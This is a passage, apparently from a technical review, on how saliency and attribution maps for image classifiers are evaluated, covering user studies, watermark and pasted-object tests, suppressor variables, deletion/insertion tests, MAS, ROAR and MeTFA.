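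Judging whether a prediction is correct is a different task from comparing two features, and a network can be wrong even when its map looks normal. Three studies from 2026 also tested something other than comparing features. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of pictures with at least two objects and chose the class that the model was focusing on. This tests whether a map highlights the right object, so participants only need to tell highlighted areas from the rest.

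*MorphoSHAP* (2026) had people name an object from a map and a partly masked picture, then choose the clearest and most accurate of several maps. It instructed them to prefer maps that covered the relevant pixels without being too broad. But participants can only judge which pixels are relevant to a person, not to the network. If a network recognised horses by a watermark, an accurate map would highlight the watermark, and participants would probably choose a different map.

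In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether plain gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can rise without an improvement in understanding. In a study by Kim and colleagues, for example, workers who compared pictures with captions were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

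## Tests on models whose important features are known

To test whether an attribution map shows which parts of a picture matter more to a network, researchers need to know the answer in advance. Nobody knows it for a network trained on ordinary photographs, so researchers build the training data themselves. If they paste a dog into every picture of every class, the dog can't help a network tell the classes apart, so a network that does the task well should depend less on the dog than on the rest of the picture. They confirm this by removing the dog and checking that the network stays accurate. Then they see whether the map gives the dog lower attributions than the rest of the picture.

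Kim and colleagues used the same idea when they asked people to compare the importance of pictures and captions. Other experiments compare the attributions directly, without human readers, so a failure can't be due to people misreading the colours.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. They used ten kinds of object, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. Every picture therefore has two correct labels. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on pictures with one part missing:

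| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so each network fails completely without the part it was trained to name but still works well without the other part. The scene network is slightly more accurate without the objects, which suggests that the objects mattered less to it than the parts of the scene they covered.

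To vary the importance of dogs in finer steps, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks. In the first network's training data, every bamboo forest image contained a dog and no other image did, so a dog was enough to identify the scene. Dogs appeared in two of the ten scene classes for the second network, and so on up to all ten for the last, where they no longer helped identify the scene. Yang and Kim then removed the dogs from the bamboo forest images and measured how much accuracy each network lost on those images.

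Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, in no clear order, for the six networks trained with dogs in one to six classes, and changed by at most 2 points for the other four. Yang and Kim describe the drop as generally decreasing as dogs become more common, but the results look more like a single step. So we know that the dog mattered more to the first six networks than to the last four, but we can't rank the networks within either group by how much it mattered.

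Yang and Kim scored attribution methods with three measures. All of them use the average attribution of a region's pixels, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1:

- The model contrast score is the region's average attribution in a network to which it matters more, minus its average attribution in a network to which it matters less.
- The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which the region has a lower attribution with an unimportant object pasted in than with the original scene showing.
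- The input independence rate is the share of pictures in which adding a patch that barely changes the network's output also changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

The contrast score compares two networks because a method that only had to give the unimportant dog a low attribution could pass by producing a blank map.

Measuring the independence rate requires a patch that is easy to see but has almost no effect on the model's scores. Yang and Kim started with the pixels of a dog and adjusted them step by step until adding them to a scene left every class score nearly the same. In one example, the scores changed by 0.2 in total, compared with an overall size of 31.9, and the patch still looked like a dog.

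Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. As dogs spread to more scene classes, its attribution to the dog fell roughly in line with the loss of accuracy. Only TCAV, which Kim and colleagues had proposed, had a better contrast score, and it gives one number for a whole concept instead of a map. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its attribution to the dog barely changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible in its maps however little the dog mattered. Most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, gave much more attribution to the dog-like patch in over 80% of the pictures, even though the patch hardly altered the output.

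The plain gradient did well on both measures that compare pictures and poorly on the one that compares networks. Yang and Kim conclude that people should choose a method by the measure that fits their purpose. They also question multiplying gradients by pixel values, as gradient times input and integrated gradients do, because a patch with large pixel values can then look important without affecting the output.

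These are good tests of whether a map responds to importance at all, but none of them compares two parts of one picture. The contrast score also depends on the rescaling. Suppose the dog has an average attribution of 2 in both networks, while the brightest pixel has 4 in one and 8 in the other. After rescaling, the dog has 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the contrast score is 0.25 even though the dog's original attribution is the same in both.

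The independence rate may also be too strict, because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. If half of the patch raised a class score by 3 points and the other half lowered it by 3, the patch would have no overall effect, but its positive half would still appear on the map. The map would correctly show that those pixels raised the score, but it would mislead anyone using it to judge whether the dog as a whole mattered.

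### Networks that have to use an artefact

Zhou and colleagues doubt that Yang and Kim knew which features their networks used. Even if dogs appear only in the bamboo forest pictures, a network could ignore them, because the bamboo alone predicts the label "bamboo forest" perfectly. They also argue that if removing part of a picture lowers accuracy, this doesn't show that the network used that part, because the network has never seen such pictures and may fail for that reason alone.

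This objection is stronger for objects on grey backgrounds than for the missing dogs. A bamboo forest without a dog is an ordinary photograph, and most of the ten networks had trained on many other scenes without dogs, so a loss of 14 to 21 points on such pictures is decent evidence that a network had used the dog. But the objection is sound in general. Zhou and colleagues examined a similar dataset from another group, in which the background always matched the animal, and found that a network trained on it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both. Nobody can say which part a correct map for that network should highlight.

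To make the original image content useless for classification, Zhou and colleagues take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability r, swapping it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5, the birds carry no information about the new labels. The researchers then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to all pictures with one of the new labels. If a network reaches 95% accuracy on this data, it must have used the artefact.

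They also thought about where the evidence is. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has it at the bottom. A network can identify the second class from the empty top edge, and a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where an artefact could have appeared, which they call the joint effective region. Their main measure is the share of attribution inside it:

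share = (sum of |R_i| inside the region) / (sum of |R_i| over the whole picture)

At r = 0.5, the share should be close to 1. The researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with one of five artefacts: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and they computed maps for these with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

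None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture. That is better than the 40% expected from a random map, but nearly a third of SHAP's attribution still fell on pixels that could not have produced the high accuracy. Methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so the maps could mislead a developer about why a network rejects a picture.

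Some of the stray attribution may correctly reflect influence on the score. The model's accuracy depends only on which class scores higher. If the artefact puts one class 9 points ahead and the bird's wing reduces the lead to 7, the model's answer stays the same even though the wing changed the score. Zhou and colleagues can therefore rule out the wing as a source of the model's accuracy, but not as an influence on a single score.

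Two further experiments tested whether attributions track how much a network relies on an artefact. In the first, as a network's accuracy improves during training at r = 0.5, the network must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of attribution should grow. It grew clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations. In the second, the artefact was made easier to see, for instance by enlarging the watermark's letters from 7 to 15 pixels. The network kept using the artefact, so its attribution should have stayed level, but SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution. This is a problem because developers most need help with artefacts they could easily miss.

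The experiment closest to the ratio reading varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became informative too. There is no single correct way to split the credit between bird and artefact, but Shapley values of accuracy set limits. For a nearly perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of information, about 1 with the artefact alone, about 1 with both, and at most r with the bird alone. Averaged over the two orders of adding them, the artefact contributes at least

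½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

The two contributions add up to 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, the artefact should get at least 70% of the credit.

With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as it should. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for pictures that contained the watermark. Zhou and colleagues found no such pattern for the other artefacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to estimate Shapley values. These results are poor given that the test was lenient enough to pass any share from 50% to 100% at r = 1. However, the limits of the predicted range concern accuracy over many pictures, while SHAP divides up one score, so a mismatch doesn't prove that SHAP estimated Shapley values wrongly.

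The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. Networks learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. They then measured the networks' attention weights, which control how much each word counts when a network combines the words of a sentence. People often read these weights as measures of importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in one such network. When only the articles in the first half of a review predicted the label, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Two equally accurate networks could thus give very different amounts of attention to the words that determined their answers.

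Models that first select a few words and then classify using only those did better. They selected nearly all the grammatical articles when every article was informative, but when only half were, they also selected uninformative ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any attribution method before using it, by training a network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature.

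### Planted triggers and an edge detector

A share of 69% is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared attribution methods with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector never uses the network, so its output can't contain information about what the network learned.

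Casper and colleagues planted faults called trojans in an image classifier. A trojan links a trigger, such as a small patch showing a smiley face, to a wrong answer, such as "bullfrog". They pasted the trigger into one in every 3,000 training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures and trained the classifier further. They placed each patch at random, varied its colours and blurred its edges so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to look for sharp borders. Pasting one of the four patch triggers into new pictures produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, so these patches almost certainly mattered to the classifier.

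They then applied 16 attribution methods from a standard software library to pictures with a patch, and measured how well each map correlated with the area the patch covered. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently. This fits what occlusion measures, which is how much the score changes when part of the picture is covered. Covering the smiley face removes the evidence for "bullfrog", so the score should drop sharply, and covering any other part should change it much less.

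The correlation is a strict standard, because a network might recognise the smiley face by its eyes and mouth alone, and a correct map highlighting only those would correlate poorly with the whole patch. But the edge detector is scored the same way, and it also responds to every other edge in the picture, which lowers its score. If an attribution method can't outscore the edge detector, a developer may learn little from its map that she couldn't learn from looking at the photograph.

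The test also made the task easier by giving every method a picture that contained the trigger, which a developer looking for unknown faults may not have. Casper and colleagues found that tools that generate pictures from scratch to produce a given answer were more useful for discovering triggers, though these also had much room for improvement.

### Watermarks with three roles in training

An edge detector can seem to identify the important feature if that feature happens to have strong edges. In their study of cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues separated importance from edge strength by keeping the watermark the same and changing only its role in training. The watermark was informative for one group of networks, uninformative for another and absent from training for the third.

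Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and calculated its relative importance:

relative importance = (average attribution per watermark pixel) / (average attribution per pixel in the picture)

A value of 1 means that the marked area got no more than its share. The watermark covered 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means that it received about 24% of all attribution. If maps reflect what a network has learned, the networks that relied on the watermark should have the highest values. The averages for marked pictures of cats were as follows:

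| Method | Informative | Uninformative | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| ε-LRP | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| αβ-LRP | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation, and αβ-LRP is a variant of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately. All five methods gave the most attribution to the watermark in networks trained on images without watermarks. They gave it slightly more in the informative case than in the uninformative one. With so many pictures, the difference is statistically clear, but it is too small to be useful for a single map.

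The presence of the watermark in the test picture accounts for 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance (R²), depending on the method. Its role in training accounts for at most 3%, but that figure compares only networks trained with an informative watermark and networks trained with an uninformative one. Developers care about this comparison because only the first kind of network has a fault. When the watermark stopped predicting the class, the faulty networks lost 0.13 on AUROC, a performance measure on which 0.5 is chance. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark stayed at 0.89 with or without it.

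If we include the networks that never saw the watermark, its role in training accounts for 8% to 31%. So the maps depend on training to some extent, but mostly in a direction that would mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. The high values for unfamiliar watermarks may still be right for single pictures, since the networks trained without the mark did slightly worse when it appeared. Testing this would require comparing each network's scores for the same picture with and without the mark, and checking whether the attributions follow the differences.

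Clark and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the methods respond mainly to visually prominent parts of the test picture. To examine this, they repeated the experiment with reversed colour codes, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP now gave the marked area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three groups of networks. Deconvolution and αβ-LRP still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

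Visual prominence did not change, so this reversal suggests a more specific cause. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply gradients by a feature's distance from the baseline, and ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in many networks. With a baseline of zero, a light watermark is far from the baseline under the usual colour code and close to it under the reversed one. A large part of the effect may therefore come from the default baseline. Clark and colleagues similarly conclude that raw pixel values matter more than edges for these methods, but they used only default settings, so they did not test other baselines.

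A second experiment gave similar results for brightness, a property of the whole picture. Networks had to tell animals from vehicles, and in the informative case many animal pictures were darker and many vehicle pictures lighter. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet in all three groups, four of the five methods gave more attribution to the brightness channel of light pictures than to that of dark ones. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in brightness only in the networks for which brightness had been informative, as a useful method should.

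The study used small convolutional networks of a single design and did not control the other information in the photographs. No outside group seems to have published a reply or a replication. The result agrees with the edge-detector comparison by Casper and colleagues, who used larger networks and a different measure. But the triggers they planted certainly changed the output, so a map that missed them was wrong, whereas a map that highlights an uninformative watermark may be right.

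### Used by the model or associated with the class

A watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs doesn't indicate the class by itself, but a network can still use it to classify images more accurately. The mark lightens the fur where it overlaps the animal, so the network could estimate the mark's brightness from the background and subtract it from the fur. A map that highlighted the mark would then correctly show that the network used it. A developer would be wrong to infer that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it less accurate.

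The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, like the empty corner that corrected for exposure in the X-ray example. There, the spot on the lung and the corner had weights of equal size, but the corner can also get the larger one. Suppose exposure affects the spot twice as strongly as the corner:

spot = disease + 2 × exposure

corner = exposure

score = spot − 2 × corner = disease

The network has found the perfect formula, and the corner's weight is twice the spot's, although the corner alone says nothing about the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns about this very misreading, in which a feature unrelated to the target seems twice as important as the informative one. There is no upper limit. In a more general version in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, both features contain random noise, and the size of the suppressor's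 weight relative to the other is

|c| × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in the informative feature and s₂ is that of the suppressor. The noisier the informative feature, the brighter the useless one becomes on a map of weights.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, which is what the model is supposed to predict. It argues that only features related to the target should count as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* turns this into a test. A method has the "statistical association property" if a nonzero attribution always indicates that the feature, taken by itself, is associated with the target. Most popular methods fail the test because they can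 give nonzero attributions to suppressors, which help the model predict the target but are not associated with it by themselves.

The argument for the property is that people use maps to draw conclusions about the world. The doctor takes the bright corner for a sign of disease, and a scientist may start looking for a mechanism. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that the model discriminates, although it may use sex only to remove the effect of sex from another feature. Tests that delete features don't catch the mistake, because the X-ray network can't correct for exposure without the corner. Its accuracy drops, so highlighting the corner looks justified.

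But the developer in the artefact check wants to know what the network does, and a method with this property could be worse for that purpose. If it hid the corner, she would not learn that a sticker placed there could change the diagnosis. The same paper claims that in a case like the X-ray example, changing the suppressor wouldn't affect the model's output. That is true if "changing" means altering the exposure of the whole picture, because each extra unit of exposure raises the spot by 2 and the corner by 1, and the score stays the same. If somebody edits only the corner, the score changes by 2 points for every unit. Whether the corner has influence therefore depends on the kind of change, and methods that vary pixels separately measure the effect of editing.

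Researchers also disagree about which of two kinds of Shapley value to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional values, which are calculated by changing features independently, were better for finding out how to alter a model's prediction. Conditional values, which take correlations into account, recovered more of the truly relevant features when the aim was scientific discovery and the model used only a few of many correlated features. The difference shrank when the model spread its weights over correlated features. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend interventional values for debugging and conditional ones for measuring how well features predict. They also cite risk management researchers who prefer conditional values because interventional ones require impossible inputs.

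Conditional values still give suppressors credit. Suppose disease and exposure in the X-ray example are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A patient has a disease value of 1 and an exposure of 0, so the spot measures 1, the corner measures 0 and the score is 1. Knowing only the corner leaves the expected score at 0. Knowing only the spot raises it to just 0.2, because most of the variation in spots comes from exposure. Knowing both raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the spot 0.6 and the corner 0.4. The corner gets credit because it shows that the exposure was average, which is useful once the spot is known.

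*Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends a method called Pattern, which relates a linear model to each feature separately. Pattern gives the corner 0, because the corner's brightness doesn't vary with the score from one patient to the next. Later versions extend the approach to some non-linear models. However, Pattern can also highlight a feature that the model ignores, if that feature varies along with the score. Such a map is useful for studying the disease, but it could mislead someone who is checking which features the network uses.

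Suppression probably isn't the main reason for the bright watermarks on cats and dogs. Only the networks trained with an uninformative watermark could have learned to subtract it, so if suppression were the main reason, they should have given the mark more attribution than the networks that never saw one. Clark and colleagues found the opposite. A network that works properly can still give a watermark high attribution because it suppresses the mark, but bright watermarks were also common in networks that had no chance to learn anything about them.

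A developer who notices a watermark on a map doesn't need the map to determine whether the watermark is associated with a class. She can count how often it appears in each class, and test the network on pictures in which it is equally common in all classes.

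## Whether larger values match larger effects when features are removed

Testing a map with planted watermarks requires specially built training data, but a removal test works on any network. A developer removes the features with the highest attributions and measures the class probability, which should fall quickly if those features matter most. Researchers compare attribution methods this way more often than any other because they don't need to know the correct attributions in advance.

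### Deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* (2018) proposed the two standard tests. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first batch with a plain value, such as black, and record the class probability.
3. Continue in order until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

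A small area is good because the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an example from *RISE* in which covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification.

Both tests use the attributions only to order the features. Suppose one map gives three features the attributions (10, 9, 1) and another gives them (10, 2, 1). The two maps get identical results because the order is the same. But the second feature looks almost as important as the first on one map and a fifth as important on the other, and at most one of these ratios can be right. A good result can therefore support reading a map as a ranking, but not reading its ratios as relative importance. The tests also can't confirm a tie.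 If two features have equal attributions, the program has to remove them either one after the other or together, and neither method shows whether removing each one alone would have the same effect.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that sharply pick out the important regions, while the insertion test favours more spread-out maps that include secondary information. The paper prefers deletion because the images in its early steps stay close to the original.

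Redundant features can make the insertion and deletion tests conflict, even in a small model. Suppose a cat classifier computes f = 4(e + w − ew) + 2k, so that ears (e), whiskers (w) or both add 4 points and a collar (k) adds 2. Inserting the ears, then the collar, then the whiskers gives scores of 4, 6 and 6, the best possible result. Deleting the parts in the same order gives 6, 4 and 0, the worst possible result, because the whiskers still supply 4 points until they are deleted. Researchers often subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to balance the two tests. For this classifier, the difference is the same for all six orders, so the combined test can't rank the parts.

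### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

In 2024, Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed a test of the ratio reading. They want a feature's attribution to be proportional to the change it causes in the output. Their test, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), inserts features in order and compares two running totals after each step k:

MR_k = the class probability with the top k features inserted, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

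DR_k = (|R_1| + … + |R_k|) / (|R_1| + … + |R_N|)

AP_k = |MR_k − DR_k|

MR is the model's response, DR is the share of the map's total attribution inserted so far, and AP is a penalty for the gap between MR and DR. The insertion score is average MR minus average AP, and higher is better. For deletion, DR starts at 1 and decreases, and the penalty is added because lower scores are better.

Suppose that inserting our three features raises the rescaled probability from 0 to 0.77, then 0.92, then 1. The map (10, 2, 1) predicts exactly these values, so it has no penalty and scores 0.67. The map (10, 9, 1) predicts 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Its average penalty is 0.07, which lowers its score to 0.60.

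The penalty can change which method scores higher. For a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.992 on ordinary insertion, and guided backpropagation scored 0.975. But the variant's map had faint attributions on many pixels that hardly affected the output. The penalty lowered the variant's score by 0.183, to 0.809, and guided backpropagation's by only 0.067, to 0.908.

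Walker and colleagues ran three experiments on MAS. In the first, they added a constant to every attribution, turning (10, 2, 1) into (20, 12, 11), for example. The order-only tests gave the same results, while the MAS results changed. In the second, they checked whether each test ranked three attribution methods in the same order across 5,000 pictures. For the network ResNet-101 on ImageNet photographs, agreement was 0.68 with MAS deletion and 0.38 with ordinary deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the third, they replaced the black baseline for deletion with random colours. The rankings before and after this change had a correlation of 0.68 with MAS and 0.37 without it.

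These results show that MAS responds to magnitudes and is more consistent, but its rankings can still be wrong. With ResNet-101, MAS regularly ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and the variant of integrated gradients. MAS gives higher scores to clean maps, and guided backpropagation produces maps with clean outlines. But Yang and Kim had found that guided backpropagation gave a pasted dog about the same attribution however little the dog mattered to the network.

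MAS also measures each feature's effect only after the brighter features are in place. In the cat classifier, using scores instead of probabilities, the map (2, 2, 2) gets an insertion result of 0.5. A map that gives the ears 4, the whiskers 0 and the collar 2 gets 0.67, although the ears and whiskers are interchangeable. The same map does badly on deletion, because the ears have two thirds of its total attribution and removing them doesn't lower the score. A good MAS result is convincing evidence for the ratio reading only when the effects of features are roughly additive.

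### Removal tests on vision transformers

*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) applied both kinds of test to vision transformers, a newer type of network. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, such as 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and relates them to each other through attention weights. The paper compared seven existing attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives each method's insertion result minus its deletion result, with its rank in brackets.

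| Method | Order only | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Input Sampling | 0.565 (1) | 0.230 (6) |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.542 (2) | 0.329 (1) |
| Transition Attention | 0.520 (3) | 0.284 (4) |
| Integrated gradients, attention version | 0.518 (4) | 0.274 (5) |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.508 (5) | 0.307 (3) |
| Grad-CAM, attention version | 0.496 (6) | 0.311 (2) |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 (7) | 0.174 (7) |

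Transformer Input Sampling, which masks patches inside the network and records the effect on the output, ranks patches in the best order, but its attributions are nearly the worst match for the effects of removing them. Grad-CAM's attributions match the effects well but rank the patches poorly. A developer who only wants to know which patches to inspect first might choose Transformer Input Sampling, but its colours would be a poor guide to how much more one patch mattered than another.

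The paper's own method builds a map directly from the tests. It first inserts whichever patch raises the class probability most, then the next, until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the full picture. In a sample of 100 pictures, this took 48 of the 196 patches on average. The method then ranks the remaining patches with a version of the deletion test, and sets the attributions so that their running total follows the model's response as closely as possible.

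This procedure doesn't allow ties, because the attributions must strictly decrease to preserve the order. If two patches raise the response equally, the method deliberately gives them different attributions, and therefore different colours, by multiplying each increase by 1 + (N − i)/N, where i is the patch's position among N patches. With two patches, equal increases of 2 become attributions of 3 and 2. With 196 patches, the factor differs only slightly between neighbours in the order, but it falls from almost 2 for the first patch to 1 for the last.

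The new maps scored 0.624 on the order-only tests and 0.497 on MAS, higher than all seven existing methods. That isn't surprising, since the method optimises those scores. It also came first in two tests that it didn't optimise, but these are also removal tests, which track accuracy as patches are removed.

### Removing and retraining

Zhou and colleagues objected that removing parts of a picture may make the network fail because the altered picture is unfamiliar, rather than because evidence is missing. This objection applies to all these tests.

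Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network that was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs fell to 0.5% on the altered ones. But new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. By this measure, missing information accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points lost, and the rest came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on.

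Their remedy was remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each attribution method, they computed maps for every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If the method had found the informative pixels, the new networks should be less accurate. They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks each time.

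The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level. Squaring their attributions, which ranks strong negative values as high as strong positive ones, put them slightly ahead of random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attributions from several noisy copies of a picture, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the attributions across such copies, did far better. Squaring may not always be best, though. Hesse et al. (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, compared 23 attribution methods and found that raw attribution values did better than earlier work had suggested.

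Retraining takes a long time. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. Suppose ears and whiskers always appear together, and the original network uses only the ears. A correct map highlights only the ears. If we remove the ears from every picture and retrain, the new network learns to use the whiskers and is just as accurate. The correct map then scores badly because a network can do without the ears, even though the original network relied on them.

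Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundancy. They reply that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that removing pixels in stages should reveal redundant groups. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using a ranking that put the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

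However, a drop in accuracy may reflect the data more than the original network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two features that are independent coin tosses, where the correct label is always the first toss. If one network uses the first toss and a badly trained one uses the second, a correct map for each would highlight the toss it uses. But for the badly trained network, a program that ignores the network and always highlights the first toss gets a better ROAR result than the correct map, because removing the first toss leaves nothing that predicts the label.

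They found a related problem in real pictures. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet one kind of blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing filter improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce confounding factors, had the same weakness. The two filters improved its results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

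The blurring result alone doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong, because blurring may remove noise from a map even though it adds no information. A second comparison is more convincing because it uses no information about the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained networks were 71% accurate after half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate after a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. ROAR therefore favours maps with large connected patches, whether or not the patches are in the right place.

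This could partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. It may also have helped Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, do well in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is beside its ROAR result. Other researchers instead keep the original network and correct its probabilities on altered inputs.

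### How large a difference must be

If one pixel has an attribution of 0.62 and another has 0.58, a reader needs to know whether a second calculation would give the same order before asking whether the first pixel mattered more. LIME's maps, for example, can differ visibly between two runs on the same picture, because each run tests different randomly altered copies of it.

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), a statistical test of whether a feature is important. MeTFA makes several slightly noisy copies of the input, ten by default, and computes an attribution map for each. It then divides the attributions into a high and a low group and uses the boundary between them as a threshold. It marks a feature as important if its attribution is above the threshold in significantly more than half of the copies, unimportant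 if it is above in significantly fewer than half, and undecided otherwise.

The calculation is the same as for ten tosses of a fair coin, which give at least nine heads with a probability of 1.1% and at least eight with a probability of 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a feature therefore has to exceed the threshold in at least nine of the ten copies. Each pixel is tested separately, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels involves 50,176 tests. About 540 pixels would pass by chance if each were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold.

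MeTFA can also give each feature a confidence interval for its median attribution, and produce a smoother map by averaging the values within the interval. In one experiment with maps from RISE, which also uses random masks, the attributions varied between noisy copies with an average standard deviation of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.04 between two pixels on these maps would therefore usually mean little, unless the noise tended to move both pixels in the same direction. MeTFA reduced the average standard deviation to about 0.05.

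The three labels don't directly compare two features. If the ears exceed the threshold in nine copies and the whiskers in eight, the ears are labeled important and the whiskers undecided, although the evidence for them is almost the same. To compare them, a developer could count the noisy copies in which the ears have a higher attribution than the whiskers. Nine out of ten would be good evidence of a difference. Six out of ten would leave open whether the two differ. To show that they are equal, she would need enough copies to rule out any difference large enough to matter to her.

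A stable difference can still be wrong, because a method that highlights every sharp edge may do so in all ten copies. An unstable difference can also be correct, as in the cat classifier, where fading the whiskers by 15% raises the slope for the ears from 0 to 0.6. This conflicts with the assumption behind MeTFA that an explanation should stay similar when the input and output barely change. Gan and colleagues found that MeTFA also made attributions for text more stable, but they tested it on an LSTM, a type of network older than today's large language models.

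### Treating a map as an order

If the sizes of attributions are unreliable, a method could provide only an order. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) proposed treating a map as a schedule for revealing a picture's pixels, starting with the most important. Earlier methods of this type searched for one mask that kept the class score high, and needed a penalty to stop the mask from revealing the whole picture. Saliency-as-Schedule instead uses a series of masks, 20 in the experiments, each adding to the area revealed by the last. It adjusts the order of the pixels so that the class score is high across the series when the masks reveal pixels, low when they hide them, or both.

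The method had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The comparisons used small images and measured insertion, deletion and the difference between them. These measures are close to what the method optimises.

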